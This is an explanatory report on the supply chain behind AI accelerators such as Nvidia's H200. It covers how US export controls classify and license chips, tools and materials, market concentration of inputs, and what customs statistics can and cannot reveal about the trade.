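# Tracking and controlling the upstream trade behind AI chips: parts, tools and materials

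## Background: how an AI chip is made and how its trade is counted and controlled

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, a type of chip originally designed for computer graphics. No country makes an accelerator from start to finish. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each do part of the work, and the parts cross several borders before a working server reaches a data centre.

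Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful accelerators, and of the machines and components Chinese firms could use to make their own. Officials who enforce these restrictions, and analysts who want to know whether they work, need to know which goods are going where. They can track finished chips and servers, or they can track upstream goods, which are those nearer the start of production: materials, machines, machine parts and chip components. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) use "upstream" this way in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, placing toolmakers such as the Dutch firm ASML upstream of the chip factories and suppliers of data-centre equipment downstream. Some policy documents use the word in the opposite sense, so readers who consult the originals will need to check which is meant.

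### From materials to a server

Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, is a useful example because recent US licensing policy has focused on it. Nvidia's engineers design the chip with electronic design automation software. The leading suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and the German-American Siemens EDA, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. This is the first border crossing, and customs officers never see it because the design is sent as a file.

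The foundry needs materials such as silicon wafers, metals, chemicals, gases, photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) and photomasks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern). Japanese firms are major suppliers of wafers and photoresist. China is a large source of several of the metals, including gallium and germanium.

Chipmaking also requires specialized tools. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask onto a wafer coated with photoresist to print one layer of the pattern. Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and inspect the result. These steps repeat many times. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron make deposition and etching tools, and KLA, also American, makes inspection tools. Each machine has its own supply chain. For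 example, a light source from Cymer, in California, may travel to the Netherlands, go into an ASML machine, and then be shipped to Taiwan before it is used to make any chips.

Foundries then fabricate the chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries, and TSMC makes the H200's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Few other companies could do this work. A plant for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and according to Carpinelli and colleagues, the know-how needed to get a profitable share of working chips out of it is hard to copy. For similar reasons, they describe most of the AI hardware business as a set of oligopolies.

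Without fast memory, a logic die would spend much of its time waiting for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked in layers, with thousands of vertical connections running through the silicon. According to CSIS, modern HBM transfers 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes per second of traditional memory. Nvidia buys its memory from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

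Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the HBM stacks into one working accelerator. Nvidia relies on a TSMC process called CoWoS, which places the die and the stacks side by side on a thin base full of very fine wiring. Korean memory therefore goes to Taiwan before it becomes part of an AI chip.

The accelerator then goes onto a board, and the board into a server. Nvidia uses contract manufacturers for this, including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Companies such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and SuperMicro build the complete servers and racks, which also hold thousands of cheaper components. Carpinelli and colleagues find this stage much harder to trace than the earlier ones, because it involves so many parts and because the work has spread from Asia to the United States and to countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. If a Mexican plant assembles the server, for example,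 a stack of Korean memory enters Taiwan, then Mexico, then the United States before it reaches a data centre in Texas.

### Two labels for the same goods

Each time goods physically cross a border, someone fills in a customs declaration that includes a Harmonized System (HS) code. The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, maintains the HS as a worldwide classification of goods. Its *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* says that the system has more than 5,000 commodity groups, each with a six-digit code, and that more than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs and trade statistics on it. The HS covers over 98 per cent of world merchandise trade. It is revised only every five or six years, which is a long time in the chip business. UNCTAD's *HS* explains that countries can add finer distinctions beyond the six digits. The United States adds four digits for exports,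 in a list called Schedule B.

Export controls use a different code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, assigns one to each type of item on its Commerce Control List. An ECCN has five characters: a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group, and three more that identify a specific entry, which defines the item by its technical parameters. Goods under BIS's authority that fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need a licence. BIS's *Classify your item* tells exporters that an ECCN is "distinct from and entirely unrelated to" the customs numbers.

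As a packaged chip, the H200 belongs to HS code 8542.31, which covers "processors and controllers, whether or not combined with memories" or various other circuits. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, which reproduces Census Bureau data, gives the description for the full US export number as "graphic processing units (GPUs)" and the unit of count as the piece. A customs officer needs no further detail to classify the chip, so a cheap graphics chip for a home computer would go on the same line.

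The H200's ECCN is 3A090: category 3 for electronics, group A for equipment and components, entry 090. BIS created the entry in October 2022 for certain high-performance chips, together with 4A090 for computers that contain them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* sets out. What decides whether a chip belongs there is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP:

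TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The H200 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The original cut-off was 4,800. In October 2023 BIS extended the control to some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die. A small chip with a modest TPP can now fall under the control if its performance density is high.

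The HS code describes what a product is, for taxing and counting, while the ECCN describes what it can do. Nobody designed the two to fit together. Because they correspond only loosely, Base shows only a "probable ECCN" beside the GPU line, with a note that exporters should verify it with BIS, and customs statistics cannot isolate the chips that a control covers.

### How a US control works

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, an exporter checks the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Any one of these can be enough to require a licence.

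The exporter first finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN entry gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the Commerce Country Chart. If the chart marks any of those reasons for the destination country, the exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless a published exception applies. A licence requirement that covers every buyer in a country, not only named ones, is a country-wide control. Chips under ECCN 3A090 have been subject to one for China since October 2022.

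The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve exports that require a licence, so a licence requirement is not a ban, although press reports often treat it as one. BIS's policy for judging applications may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or case-by-case review, and it can change that policy without changing the requirement. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named the H200 and a rival from the American firm AMD as examples. Nvidia got its first H200 licence the following month, for small amounts and specific customers. According to the *2026 Annual Report*, the licence required Nvidia to bring the chips into the United States for inspection before shipping them to China, and to pay a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States. Nvidia did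 not yet know whether China would allow the chips in.

Export controls also depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence because BIS considers their activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. For many listed firms, the list covers even ordinary EAR99 goods, and in that respect it reaches further than a country-wide control. But it applies only to the organisations it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the case of Honor, a phone business that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold to a government-tied consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the whole rule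 that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Listing a company does not by itself stop trade with it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed companies, Huawei and SMIC (China's largest foundry), according to figures the Congressional Research Service cites. Actual shipments may have been much smaller than the value licensed.

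Controls can also depend on how goods will be used. Under an end-use rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods will serve a specified purpose, even if neither the item nor the buyer would otherwise require one. BIS has applied such rules since October 2022 to the development and production of advanced chips in China, and to supercomputers. The weakness of these rules is that it is hard to know what happens inside a factory. CSIS describes two SMIC plants, one for advanced chips and one for older types, connected by an enclosed bridge with an overhead track that carried wafers between them. A tool sold legally to the plant for older chips could therefore help make advanced ones.

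This is simple enough for goods that leave from an American port, but much of the trade described earlier never passes through one. BIS has two ways of claiming authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US controls if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. If a Japanese firm sells a $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20 per cent and the firm can ship it to China without US permission, at least under this rule. If the parts are worth $3 million, the share is 30 per cent and the firm needs permission. BIS can also set the share at zero, so that any controlled American part brings the whole machine under US controls, as it did for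 one class of lithography equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

The foreign direct product rule, or FDPR, applies US export controls to foreign-made products based on how they were made. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain nothing American, but the factory almost certainly used American tools or software to make it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) divides an FDPR into a product scope, which sets out the technology and items covered, and a second scope, which specifies a destination, end use or end user. Both must be met for the rule to apply. In May 2020, BIS extended its controls to foreign chipmakers that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. This let the US government restrict sales from Taiwan to China that involved no American company, which is why US rules matter so much to firms in third countries.

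### The controls from 2018 to 2026

- August to October 2018: Congress gave BIS its present legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act, and BIS put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List.
- May 2019 to December 2020: BIS listed Huawei, wrote the Huawei FDPR and then listed SMIC.
- October 2022: BIS introduced country-wide controls on advanced AI chips and on some of the tools for making them.
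- October 2023: BIS tightened the chip definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which caught the A800 and H800, two models that Nvidia had designed for China to stay just under the first limits.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more chipmaking tools, and widened the FDPR.
- January to May 2025: the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.
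- April to August 2025: BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20, another model made for China, and then began to grant such licences.
- January 2026: BIS opened the H200 to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips in data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

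Chip sales to China have resumed unevenly. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under its H20 licences of August 2025, partly because the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not say whether the halt would be permanent.

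## Reasons to watch inputs instead of finished products

Nvidia's licensed sales to China are easy to follow because the company reports them to its investors. Accelerators are harder to trace after the sale, because they may change hands several times before reaching whoever runs them. Analysts who study inputs hope to detect the trade earlier. They have five reasons: inputs come from few suppliers, they cross borders as separate items, they are shipped before the chip is made, the machines among them last much longer than chips, and a ban on chips does little if the buyer can make its own. These reasons don't depend on one another, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

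### Few suppliers

A good that only a handful of firms make is easier to watch, because there are fewer factories to inspect, fewer accounts to read and fewer governments to persuade. Two reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, rely on this reasoning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabrication plants that inspectors would have to monitor at fewer than 20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips in accelerators, mostly on versions of one process that probably only two or three plants can run. It adds that ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet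 (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns.

The economist Piyush Akimitsu has tried to put every stage on one scale. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one participant's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. TSMC has about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100 points. The rest of the market would add only 100 points if a single rival held it all, and 10 if ten rivals held 1 per cent each. Where a source lumps small producers together, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so the published figures are lower bounds.

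Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, equivalent to fewer than about five and a half equal-sized firms.

Akimitsu's figures for the stages closest to chips, with AI models and cloud computing for comparison, are as follows.

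| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not given |
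| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not given |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | not given |
| Chipmaking tools, all types | 70% (five firms) | not given |
| Tungsten production | 79% (China) | 6,242 |
| Silicon metal production | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Akimitsu gives each one a confidence label, from "measured" for official statistics down to "proxy" for a substitute with a known gap. The gallium shares come from the US Geological Survey. The memory and packaging shares are estimates by market-research firms, and the figure for AI models comes from a single service that routes users' requests. The EUV score is at its maximum "by construction", because Akimitsu knew that ASML was the only maker and entered 100 per cent. The table also switches from firms to countries partway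 down. China's 99 per cent of gallium may come from many Chinese companies, which matters to an inspector who wants few factories to visit, but not to a government worried about a Chinese export ban.

Akimitsu's conclusion that concentration rises towards the raw materials holds for the broad contrast between AI models and physical inputs, but the pattern is less regular within the chip supply chain, as the row for chipmaking tools shows. If five firms split 70 per cent of the market equally, their shares would contribute only 980 points, below the 1,800 mark. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on technology controls at the White House and State Department, put the leading five toolmakers' share higher, at 80 to 85 per cent, in his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). An equal split of 85 per cent would still contribute only 1,445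 points.

Whether the tool market is concentrated depends on where one draws its boundary. A chipmaker cannot substitute an etching machine for a lithography machine, so it does not really choose between Lam Research and ASML. For the most advanced tools, McGuire puts the combined share of the five firms at 100 per cent in lithography, etching, deposition, inspection and photomask production. Akimitsu draws the other boundaries narrowly for the same reason, around single steps that a buyer cannot avoid.

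### What the index leaves out

The supply of finished AI accelerators is about as concentrated as that of many of their inputs, at least at the moment of first sale. As the table shows, one firm sells about 86 per cent of accelerators. That share alone adds 7,396 points to the market's concentration score, far more than the score for the whole HBM market. Having few suppliers is thus a much stronger reason to track inputs instead of servers, which many companies build, than instead of accelerators as they leave the packaging plant.

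The index is also a snapshot of shares. It cannot show how quickly a new supplier could enter. Compare gallium, at 9,804, with HBM, at 4,174. Gallium has no mines of its own. Refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western plants already process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. An assessment that Akimitsu cites puts the potential supply from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. Adding recovery equipment to a working refinery is a much smaller job than learning to make HBM, even though the index ranks gallium as by far the more concentrated market. (Price is the obstacle. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.)

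Some inputs are also harder to control than their scores suggest. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that design software and intellectual property are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment. A government may therefore find it harder to withhold software over the long term, even if few firms sell it. The defence publication War on the Rocks compares American leverage over semiconductors with Chinese leverage over rare earths on five measures other than market share, including durability, replaceability and precision, and judges the American position stronger and longer-lasting. Akimitsu's index could not have shown this difference, because it gives rare-earth processing and advanced packaging the same score of 8,100.

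Concentration does not reveal what a cut-off would cost, either. Akimitsu deals with this through the input's share of the product's total cost. For small changes:

percentage change in product cost = cost share × percentage change in input price

If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a 10 per cent rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.01 per cent, which nobody would notice. But a factory that could not get any gallium could not make the chip at all. The danger with cheap, essential inputs is loss of supply, and an analyst who followed only the final product's price would have little warning of it. It is more useful to track the quantities of these inputs being shipped.

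### Visibility

One argument for watching inputs is that they are more visible than finished products. It assumes that goods become harder to identify as manufacturers combine them. For example, once a manufacturer has mounted an accelerator in a server, the customs declaration at the next border describes a server, while a stack of HBM shipped from South Korea to Taiwan is still a separate item.

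Finished hardware can also be hidden after it arrives. Scher and Thiergart describe how a government could try to hide a large AI project from foreign inspectors by spreading 100,000 accelerators over 20 connected sites, with 5,000 at each. They calculate that each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Power use alone would not reveal such a site, because some 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and most data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about inspectors' chances. They think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Both teams conclude that following chips from the factory onward is safer than searching for them later.

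Moving upstream does not remove the problem, because inputs get built into other products too. A laser is hidden inside a lithography machine just as an accelerator is hidden inside a server. Some inputs never appear in trade records. When TSMC makes a logic die in Taiwan and packages it there, the die crosses no border, so nobody fills in a customs form. Advanced packaging has one of the highest scores in Akimitsu's table, yet this part of its supply is missing from trade statistics. An inspector inside the plant could see it, but outside analysts do not have that access.

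### Early warning

Chipmakers have to order machines before they can expand, and packaging plants need memory before they can finish an accelerator. Tracking these inputs can therefore reveal a change in production early enough to respond.

ASML's order book gives an idea of the lead time. According to Tom's Hardware, the company sold €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025 and ended the year with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders. At that pace, the backlog was about 14 months of sales. Chips made with ASML's machines would come later still, because a factory has to receive and install the equipment first.

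Equipment orders give an early but imprecise signal of AI chip production. A lithography machine on order may end up making phone processors, ordinary memory or parts for accelerators, and its owner can change the mix after delivery. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, reports that about half of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from memory manufacturers. That suggests memory production will grow, but it doesn't show how much of the new output will be HBM. Buyers who expect new restrictions also have a reason to order early, and McGuire describes Chinese chipmakers as stockpiling lithography machines. A jump in orders may therefore reflect fear of the next rule as much as a plan to produce more chips next year.

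Tracking finished accelerators gives less warning than tracking inputs but more certainty, because their design is settled and their performance is known by the time a packaging plant ships them. Analysts have to decide how much certainty to give up for an extra year or more of warning, which depends on whether a government could make good use of that time.

### How long tools and chips last

A chipmaking tool keeps producing chips for many years, while each chip loses its value within a few. Scher and colleagues build this difference into their proposed treaty. Members could normally sell accelerators to one another, with tracking, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the consensus of the treaty's governing council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. They worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

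Suppose accelerators are useful for four years. A country that receives a single shipment of 400,000 has no useful ones left after that. A country with a factory that makes 100,000 a year has 400,000 in use by the end of the fourth year and can keep that number for as long as the factory runs.

There is good evidence that chipmaking tools last. Powers (2023), *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article in ASML's own magazine, reports that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems the company sold over the previous 30 years were still active, or more than 5,000 machines at the end of 2022. ASML was promoting its refurbishment business, and many of the oldest machines make simple chips for cars, medical equipment and telecoms, not accelerators. The figure therefore shows how long machines keep running, which is longer than they stay useful for advanced work.

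The useful life of an accelerator is disputed, mostly because large sums in company accounts depend on it. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, puts it at one to three years, while companies assume five or six in their accounts. The estimate rests partly on an unnamed Google engineer's remark that heavily used chips survive one to two years, three at most, and partly on obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times faster than the older H100. The investor Michael Burry made a related accusation in late 2025, estimating that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) also reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers these fears overstated.

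Analysts at SiliconANGLE defend the longer figure, describing six years as an emerging standard because owners can move older chips to lighter work. Microsoft's record with earlier chips supports this view. ornncompute notes in *On GPU Depreciation* that Microsoft's cloud service retired several generations of Nvidia chips about seven to nine years after their launch. That is an upper limit on their service life, since Microsoft may have installed many of them well after launch, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hardware usually fails within three years.

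Much of the disagreement comes from confusing when a chip breaks with when it stops being worth running. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up from the same Princeton centre, explains the second. If the electricity and cooling for an H100 cost more than customers will pay for its output, the chip is worth almost nothing even though it works. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, makes the same contrast with fibre-optic networks, which stayed useful long after the investment boom that paid for them. Old chips lose their value because better ones are available, but a Chinese company barred by export controls from buying the better ones has good reason to run its old chips for longer. Estimates from American data centres therefore probably understate how long a shipment to China remains useful.

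A lithography machine lasts considerably longer than a chip, even if the chip lasts nine years. But this long life also weakens any control that comes late, because machines that China bought before a restriction keep working after it. Campanella and Haigh (2025) point to Huawei's Mate 60 phone of August 2023, which contained a chip made with a 7-nanometre process (an advanced generation, though behind the leaders). Chinese factories can make such chips on older machines, at a higher cost.

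This is why some analysts want to follow maintenance as well as sales. In the first quarter of 2026, maintenance and upgrades brought in €2.5 billion of ASML's nearly €8.8 billion in revenue, according to heise online. McGuire argues that China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet machines (the generation before EUV) running without ASML's help, so ASML has some influence over a machine long after selling it. Second-hand equipment also needs tracking, since 12 of the 79 lithography systems ASML sold that quarter were refurbished.

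### Whether the buyer can make the chip

A chip ban keeps chips from a buyer only if the buyer has no other source. McGuire says the American ability to restrict chips depends on China "not being able to make those chips itself". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also links other governments' power to withhold chips to China's reliance on foreign ones. If they are right, anyone who wants to know whether a chip ban will last has to look at chipmaking tools, even if chip sales are well recorded.

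Figures from McGuire, who was asking Congress for stricter controls on chipmaking tools, suggest that China is still far from self-sufficient in them. Tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced factory. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 per cent of the world market and 14 per cent of their home market. A factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has said that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines, although he has an obvious interest in how investors and governments see his competitors.

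Critics reply that controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. A Chinese factory that used to buy American machines because they were better now has to consider a Chinese supplier, which gains revenue, experience and a customer willing to put up with early faults. Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023. If that growth continued long enough, the governments that now control tools would lose both their leverage and their ability to track the trade, since sales of Chinese machines to Chinese factories don't appear in foreign companies' accounts.

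CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* disputes this. It cites a September 2024 review in which Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, expected China to beat the self-sufficiency targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing, but perhaps to miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS argues that a field's complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do, and that China progressed most in fields with no controls.

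This is a useful correction to the claim that controls are the main cause of Chinese progress, but it doesn't settle the question. Governments chose to restrict equipment partly because China was weak there and foreign suppliers were strong, so progress in those fields would likely be slow whether or not the controls gave local toolmakers some help. Measuring that help would require knowing how fast the same firms would have grown without the controls, and a comparison between easy and difficult industries cannot show that.

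The necessity argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes imply. A company without access to domestic chips can still smuggle foreign ones or rent computing power abroad, and neither would appear in tool records. Domestic production can also matter without completely replacing imports. According to McGuire, China was probably already making some 7-nanometre AI chips in 2025, so the useful question is how many it can make and how good they are.

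### Capacity and use

Governments ultimately care about who has computing power and whether they are using it to train an AI model, design a weapon or run a shopping website. Tracking inputs reveals very little about this, and at best shows how many accelerators a country or company could make.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to tracking data centres partly because the chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate. Most data centres do other work, and inspecting all of them would intrude on many people for little benefit. The same reasoning counts against going further upstream. Each step back from the chip, first to the factory that made it and then to the supplier of the factory's lithography machines, brings in more products and customers that have nothing to do with AI.

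If a government moves from watching inputs to restricting them, the harm to civilian users is therefore a serious drawback. McGuire wants the United States to restrict every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced factories use. Most factories making chips at 90 nanometres or below also use that size, including those that supply ordinary electronics. McGuire sees the effect on these factories, which a critic would call collateral damage, as a benefit because it would also slow China's growth in older types of chip. China made 34 per cent of the world's older chips in 2023. People who want to limit Chinese AI may still disagree about the proposal, depending on whether they also want to limit Chinese production of chips for cars and household appliances.

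Inputs differ in how specific they are to AI chips. Lithography machines serve almost the whole chip industry, and logic factories make phone chips on some of the same lines as accelerators. HBM is much more specific, and Scher and colleagues list a large amount of it among the features that distinguish current AI chips from other chips. They suggest starting with HBM production, logic dies and packaging, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Inspectors would then follow each accelerator from the factory until it is installed in a declared data centre, where further monitoring would check what it is doing.

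## What customs statistics show and hide

No inspectors can yet follow every accelerator out of the factory, and analysts outside government rely mostly on customs statistics, which are public, cover nearly every country and go back decades. For each type of good, the statistics give the value of a country's imports and exports, the partner country and usually the weight or number of pieces. They don't name the companies involved.

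Customs statistics are good at showing large shifts in trade. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, US Federal Reserve, 2026) found that Taiwan's exports of servers, graphics cards and related parts to the United States reached about 14 per cent of Taiwan's GDP in the second quarter of 2025. It is much harder to tell from customs statistics how many AI chips went where.

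### Codes that mix AI chips with other goods

No six-digit HS code covers AI chips alone. Customs officers classify a good by what it is when it crosses the border, so the code changes as a chip is built into larger products. An H200 could travel as a packaged chip, on a card, on a baseboard (a large circuit board that holds several accelerators) or inside a server, and each has a different code.

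| HS code | Official category | AI-related goods | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators as packaged chips | Laptop processors, controllers for household appliances |
| 8542.32 | Memories | HBM stacks | Ordinary memory for phones and computers |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards, PC motherboards |
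| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator baseboards | Adapter units for ordinary computers |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Servers for websites and offices |
| 8486 | Machines for making semiconductors and flat panels | Lithography, etching and deposition tools | Machines for making solar cells and displays |

Customs codes mix AI goods with other products so much that even carefully chosen examples can be wrong. De Soyres and colleagues illustrate the AI goods in code 8473.30 with Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, which people mostly buy to play video games.

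The extra digits in American codes now separate GPUs from other processors. Until July 2024, the United States recorded all imported processors and controllers under one ten-digit code, 8542.31.0001. International Trade Today's *ITC Issues Semiannual Revision to 2024 HTS* (2024) lists the 13 codes that replaced it, including 8542.31.0040 for GPUs. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under the GPU code were far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because many GPUs arrive already mounted on cards or in servers. Data for the code also begin only in mid-2024, so they cannot show how trade changed when the first chip controls took effect in October 2022.

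Sometimes even the government is unsure which customs code a board belongs under. In the autumn of 2021, the cryptocurrency miner Atlas Power imported Nvidia boards from China, each with a GPU, memory and supporting electronics. Customs officers classified them under 8473.30, as computer parts. When Atlas Power went to court over a 25 per cent tariff, the government's lawyers argued that the boards belonged under 8543.90, which covers parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade chose 8473.30, but Atlas Power still had to pay the tariff. Choosing 8543.90 might have encouraged importers to move similar boards out of the codes that economists use to measure AI trade.

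Chipmaking tools have their own customs heading, 8486, but it also covers machines for making solar cells, which are semiconductor devices too. Manufacturers make most solar cells from silicon wafers, using some of the same steps as chipmakers. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* adds up four codes from this heading and two for instruments that test and inspect chips. Its total includes some solar machinery and parts of machines for making flat-panel displays, and leaves out some chip tools that fall under other codes. Chinese companies are the world's largest producers of solar machinery, so Chinese exports under 8486 are an especially poor measure of how much China's chip-tool makers sell abroad. Chinese imports should be a better measure of the chip tools China buys from abroad, because China has less need to import solar machinery.

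### The same shipment under different codes

An international shipment should appear in the statistics twice, as the seller's export and as the buyer's import. Economists call the two records mirror data and compare them to look for errors.

De Soyres and colleagues made this comparison for trade between Taiwan and the United States in July 2025. Both governments recorded a total of roughly $13 billion under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but they classified the goods differently. The United States put most of the value under 8471.50, the code for servers. Taiwan recorded more under 8471.80 and 8473.30, the codes for other computer units and for parts.

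Someone using only the American figures would conclude that Taiwan mainly ships finished servers, while the Taiwanese figures suggest that it mainly ships boards and parts for assembly elsewhere. Adding the three codes together removes the disagreement, but the total no longer distinguishes a server from a spare part. Combining the codes also doesn't help statistical studies that treat each six-digit code as a separate product.

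Matching export and import totals suggest that honest trade was recorded accurately, but they are little help in detecting smuggling. Both governments rely on what companies declare, often from the same invoice. If a smuggler declares accelerators as ordinary computer parts at both ends, the two records will match even though both are wrong.

### Chips inside other products

Many chips enter a country inside other products, and the shortfall in recorded GPU imports is one result. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025) estimates that chips worth around $50 billion a year enter the United States this way.

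Miller starts from world chip sales of $627 billion in 2024. He assumes that the United States uses 25 per cent of the world's chips, because it has about a quarter of the world economy, and that it makes 10 per cent of them. It also imports $40 billion of chips that cross the border as chips. The calculation is:

- chips used: 25% × $627 billion = $157 billion
- chips made in the United States: 10% × $627 billion = $63 billion
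- chips imported as chips: $40 billion
- chips imported inside other goods: $157 billion − $63 billion − $40 billion = $54 billion

Miller gives American production as $68 billion, apparently an arithmetical error, which would leave $48 billion. Correcting it hardly affects an estimate of "around $50 billion".

The assumptions affect the answer far more. If Americans used 20 per cent of the world's chips, the answer would fall to $23 billion, and at 30 per cent it would rise to $85 billion. A country's share of the world economy is only a rough guide to its share of chip use, especially when American companies are building so many data centres. The estimate of production is just as rough, since it assumes that American chips are worth about as much as the world average.

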